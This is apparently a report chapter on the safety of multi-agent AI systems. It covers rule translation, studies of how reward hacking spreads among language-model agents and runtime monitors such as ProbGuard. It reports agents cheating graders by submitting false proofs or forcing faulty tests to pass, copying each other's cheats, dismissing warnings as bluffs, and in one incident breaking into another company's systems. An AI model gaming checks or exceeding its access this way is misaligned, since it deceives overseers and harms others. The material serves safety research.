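Contracts, monitors and shared rule sets all depend on somebody translating requirements into a form that a computer can check. Language models can do this quickly, but their translations may look correct when they aren't. The translation success rates mentioned earlier come from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into the planning language PDDL. GPT-4o succeeded 25% of the time, although 96.1% of its translations had valid syntax, and the best specially trained model succeeded 34% of the time.

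On a different benchmark, for temporal logic, 44.4% of translations were correct without help and 86.1% were correct when users could clarify what they meant. These numbers aren't comparable with those for PDDL because the tests differ. The models are also old, and current ones probably do better.

Some requirements are ambiguous. "Each survivor gets one rescuer", for example, could mean at least one, at most one or exactly one. If the translator chooses "at most one", the rule allows a memory in which nobody is rescuing anyone.

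An 86.1% chance of translating each requirement correctly may not be enough for a whole rule set. If errors are independent, ten requirements will all be translated correctly only about 22% of the time. In Zaichyk's design, every agent checks proposals against the same rules, so one mistranslated rule would cause the same error in all 250 agents, and having more of them check each proposal would not reveal it.

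## Cheating that spreads among AI agents: measuring an emergent property

Unlike the agents in Zaichyk's rescue simulation, which followed short scripts, agents built on language models can pick up bad habits from one another. In 2026, several research groups measured how one such habit, reward hacking, spreads through a group of agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

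### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in the proof language Lean. The researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library. Whenever the grading software passed a submission, the system copied it into the library for all the agents to study, and only the agent that submitted it could earn credit for that problem. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would be detected, but only the grader enforced this.

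In just under an hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one of them got stuck, found a flaw in the grader and submitted a false proof. Others came across false proofs in the library and worked out the method, and within 27 minutes no problems were left.

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Dismissed the rules and cheated | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
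| Never noticed | 62% |

The objectors audited the library, warned other agents, called for a boycott and asked the organisers to reopen the problems. None of this worked, because they could not enforce it. The grader kept accepting false proofs, and the agents sent their complaints to an address that nobody checked until the run was over.

One run is enough to show that a group like this can violate the safety property "no false proof enters the library", but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but mentions no comparison group whose members couldn't see each other's work. Without one, we can't tell how many of the 14 agents that cheated would have found the flaw by themselves. The same uncertainty applies to an incident that Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In July 2026,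 agents that OpenAI was evaluating coordinated through unintended channels and broke into another company's systems.

### What makes an agent copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that make the missing comparisons. Each agent gets a programming problem and some tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails that test. The instructions forbid tailoring code to the tests and require an agent that can't finish to stop and explain why. An agent cheats if it makes the faulty test pass anyway.

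Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast probably overstates the effect, because live teammates produced the records, and a team with an entirely honest record may have had a problem that tempted nobody to cheat. Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by choosing what each record contained. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is still very large, but the main model's baseline is 44% rather than 4%.

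Most of that 44% seems to come from one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. A third of the agents in the original teams also cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen another's work. Vaid calls this spontaneous emergence, but it isn't emergent in the sense of arising from interactions between agents. Testing a single agent with the same sentence would have revealed this cheating.

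Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them went on to cheat. A runtime monitor would presumably have the same weakness if it blocked a bad action but left a description of it where other agents could read it.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record didn't say whether the system had accepted the cheat, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record carried no labels, but 82% did when it marked the cheat as accepted. This may partly explain why DeepMind's objectors had so little effect, since the grader had already accepted the false proofs by the time they complained.

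### Networks of 256 agents

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 were live agents, and each saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels.

On the first problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions.

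### A swarm-style model of the spread

The two percentages can serve as probabilities in the kind of model researchers use for robot swarms. This model is an illustration, not a forecast. The agents are identical, and each has four neighbours. In every round, each agent cheats with probability 0.44 if any neighbour cheated in the previous round and 0.02 otherwise.

Let x be the share of agents that cheated in the last round. The mean-field approximation treats the four neighbours as independent random members of the population, so the probability that none of them cheated is (1 − x)⁴. The share in the next round is therefore

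0.44 × [1 − (1 − x)⁴] + 0.02 × (1 − x)⁴ = 0.44 − 0.42(1 − x)⁴

| Round | Share cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 8 | 36% |
| Eventually | 38% |

The share stops changing when x = 0.44 − 0.42(1 − x)⁴, which gives x ≈ 0.38.

While cheaters are rare, each one exposes four neighbours and raises each neighbour's probability of cheating by 0.42, and so produces about 4 × 0.42 = 1.68 new cheaters. Cheating grows because this number is above one. If a warning lowered the 0.44 to 0.20, the number would drop to 0.72 and the share of cheaters would settle at about 6%. Roughly halving individual agents' response would therefore cut cheating in the group to less than a sixth of its level without the warning.

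On a real grid the share would be somewhat below 38%, because cheaters cluster and expose the same neighbours to cheating. Vaid did find less cheating in clustered networks (26%) than in randomly linked ones (34%), though there were too few networks to be sure the difference was real.

The model can be adapted to the actual experiment by giving each agent six neighbours, a quarter of them planted and honest. Starting from the observed 11%, it predicts that about a third of the agents cheat three rounds later, close to the observed 30%. This agreement is weak evidence, because both of the model's probabilities came from the same networks. The model is wrong for the second problem, where a 2% rate of cheating would have produced about 60 cheats in 3,055 submissions even without copying, but there were none.

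### Why 44% is not a transmission probability

A transmission probability is the chance that seeing a neighbour cheat causes an agent to cheat. The observed 44% also includes agents that would have cheated anyway. Some agents in the networks cheated before any of their neighbours had. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have led some agents to cheat, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none did when the record was empty.

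Differences between problems can create a gap like the one between 44% and 2% with no copying at all. Suppose half of all agents work on a tempting problem, where each cheats with probability 0.44, and the other half on a problem where each cheats with probability 0.02. Nobody looks at anybody else's work. With six neighbours each, 97% of the agents on the tempting problem have a cheating neighbour by chance, but only 11% of those on the other problem do. Pooling the two groups gives the following rates:

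- 40% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat.
- 3% of agents without one cheat.

The experiments with planted records show that Vaid's agents did copy, but those experiments measured the effect of reading a record. The network figures don't separate copying from shared causes. They also group agents that had one cheating neighbour with agents that had six, so they don't give a probability per contact.

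### Agents that differ

Most swarm models assume identical agents. A network that runs one language model comes fairly close to this, but a network that mixes different models doesn't. In Vaid's experiments, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a very different ranking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until the models cheated, then showed the small models' code to 14 other models. With ten examples from one of the small models, the share of submissions that cheated ranged from zero to 85% across the 14 models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. So a modeller can't safely assume that a company's models resist copying in general, and would have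 to measure the response for each version and each kind of task.

Even one unusual agent can change the behaviour of a whole population. In their letter-naming experiments, Ashery and colleagues tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They started with a population in which every agent remembered using the same letter, then added agents that always used the other one. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker of the two letters without any stubborn agents.

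Earlier experiments with people suggested a threshold of about 25%. For language models, the threshold varies with the model and the convention already in place. The population settled into a mixture below the threshold, so a test with slightly too few stubborn agents would make a fragile convention look stable.

### Errors that copies share

Vaid's second problem also shows why it is risky to treat agents as independent. Each live agent produced its own text, but all of them behaved honestly on one problem and many cheated on the other. Copies of a model have the same tendencies, so a problem that makes one copy likely to cheat probably makes the others likely to cheat too.

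Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

This makes a second opinion less useful. By a standard formula, if n forecasts have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts.

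| Forecasters | Correlation | Three are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| People | 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 |

These were older models, and forecasting isn't the same as deciding whether to cheat. But better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both erred, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

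Anderson recommends running the monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family. This is sensible, since copies of the same model must share even more weaknesses than different models in the same family do. But the forecasting result suggests that using a different supplier won't by itself make the monitor's errors independent of the agents' errors.

### Agents that remember

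In the illustrative model, an agent forgets each round before the next begins. To test whether real agents also forget, Vaid gave them a second problem with an empty record.

| Before the second problem | Cheated on the second problem |
|---|---|
| The same agent had seen an accepted cheat | 70% |
| The same agent had seen an empty record | 32% |
| Another agent had seen an accepted cheat and left notes | 39% |

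The habit of cheating can therefore carry over from one task to the next within a conversation, and replacing the agent with a fresh one mostly removes it. Designers can limit the spread this way, but the carry-over means they can't predict an agent's behaviour from its current neighbours alone.

A modeller can deal with memory by making it part of the agent's state. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for the two-word naming game. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 possible memories. The researchers made a table of how likely the language model was to choose each word given each memory, then ran simulations from the table without calling the model again. The results agreed closely with direct runs of the language models.

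With the table, they could study populations of thousands and write mean-field equations for the share of agents with each memory. In most cases, one word won every run once the population was large enough. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A single Llama agent favoured one word, but populations of six or more tended to settle on the other, so tests on groups of up to five would have missed the reversal. The size of six resembles an emergence threshold, but it comes from simulations at selected sizes and has not been proved to hold for every larger population.

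This is probably the best example so far of a swarm model that describes language-model agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) adds some support. As the share of agents supporting an opinion grew, an agent's chance of adopting it followed the same S-shaped curve in groups of 20 to 500 agents. Two numbers describe the curve, one for the pull of the majority and one for the bias towards an opinion. In larger groups, the pull was the same or slightly stronger and the bias tended to be smaller, so a curve measured in a small group could understate conformity in a large one.

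Both methods depend on a small, fixed set of choices. An agent choosing between two words has 1,365 possible memories, but an agent that reads six neighbours' programs has far too many to list.

### Rules that change during the run

Language-model agents can respond differently to the same cheat as circumstances change, whereas a robot running the alpha algorithm always applies the same threshold. The 5% of DeepMind's agents that cheated after first refusing had seen others cheat without consequences, and one of them concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. In experiments, Vaid cut copying from 96% to 68% by adding one line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance.

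Hu and colleagues derived a condition for growth that makes the fixed rule explicit. In their chains, each coder sees k accepted programs from the coder before it. Let θ be the probability that it cheats when exactly one of these is a cheat, and u the probability that it produces an acceptable program when none is. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share by

R = kθ/u

Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.1. On an easy task with u = 0.8, R is 0.625 and the cheats die out because honest programs displace them from the examples. On a hard task with u = 0.4, R is 1.25 and the cheats spread. A group could therefore pass every test on easy tasks and fail on hard ones, even if the agents' disposition to cheat stayed the same.

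The theorem assumes that the examples are independent random draws, that θ and u stay fixed, and that nobody cheats without having seen a cheat. The last assumption fails for Vaid's teams, where a third of the members cheated when the record was empty. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities may not stay fixed either. As cheats passed along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the code picked up comments that justified the cheating, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive. On hard tasks, the estimate of R was above one when the examples included such comments. An estimate of R made at the start of a run may therefore be too low a few steps later.

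### Twenty thousand agents but twelve networks

Vaid reports 20,111 agents, but this figure counts sessions, so an agent is counted again in every round. The network experiment accounts for 9,167 of these sessions, from 2,292 agents over four rounds. That is a large sample for studying how an agent responds to a record. Agents that only read planted records can't influence each other, and Vaid's analysis allows for differences between problems.

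For a property of a whole network, such as "no more than 5% of agents ever cheat", each network gives one observation. Its agents read each other's work, so their behaviour is correlated. Even if all 20,111 sessions had been separate agents in networks of 256, they would have made only 78 networks. The last column gives the failure rates that could be ruled out with 95% confidence if every trial had been clean.

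| Independent trials | Rules out failure rates above |
|---|---|
| 12 networks | 22% per network |
| 78 networks | 3.8% per network |
| 20,111 agents | 0.015% per agent |

The twelve networks also ran under different conditions. The published counts imply that four had silent honest agents on the first problem, four had warnings, and four worked on the second problem. So the rise from 11% to 30% comes from four networks and one programming problem. This is enough to show that cheating can spread through a network, but far too little data to estimate how often it does.

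### Learning a model from an agent's logs

All these models need a source of probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a runtime monitor that learns them from an agent's logs. It looks further ahead than monitors that check one action at a time. One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. An expert lists the relevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
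2. The software counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. In the example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", a probability of 0.17. The software can add one to the count of every permitted move, so that a move missing from the logs doesn't appear impossible.
3. The resulting Markov chain goes into PRISM, which calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
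4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability for its current state. If this is below a chosen limit, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns if the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
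| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the agent was the better compromise. It cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and kept four fifths of the completed tasks, whereas the strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also nearly all task completions.

The method was also applied to a simulated car that doesn't use a language model. A limit of 0.3 caused no false alarms and gave up to 15.8 seconds of warning before a violation, though less than a second in three of seven scenarios. A limit of 0.7 gave up to 38.7 seconds of warning but also set off a false alarm on every safe run.

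The learned probabilities have no formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but they calculate that the household agent would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. They also point out that the future may depend on more than the current state, in which case extra runs wouldn't correct the model.

They didn't test the monitor on a network, where both problems would be worse. Logs of an agent working alone would be misleading once it could read its neighbours' work, since the same model cheated 7% of the time alone and 96% of the time when it could see one accepted cheat. The list of facts would have to include what the agent had seen. With 16 states per agent, a network of 256 interchangeable agents has more than 10²⁴ possible counts of how many agents are in each state. Each recorded run would also have to cover the whole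 network, so even the minimum of 530 runs would require about 136,000 agent runs.
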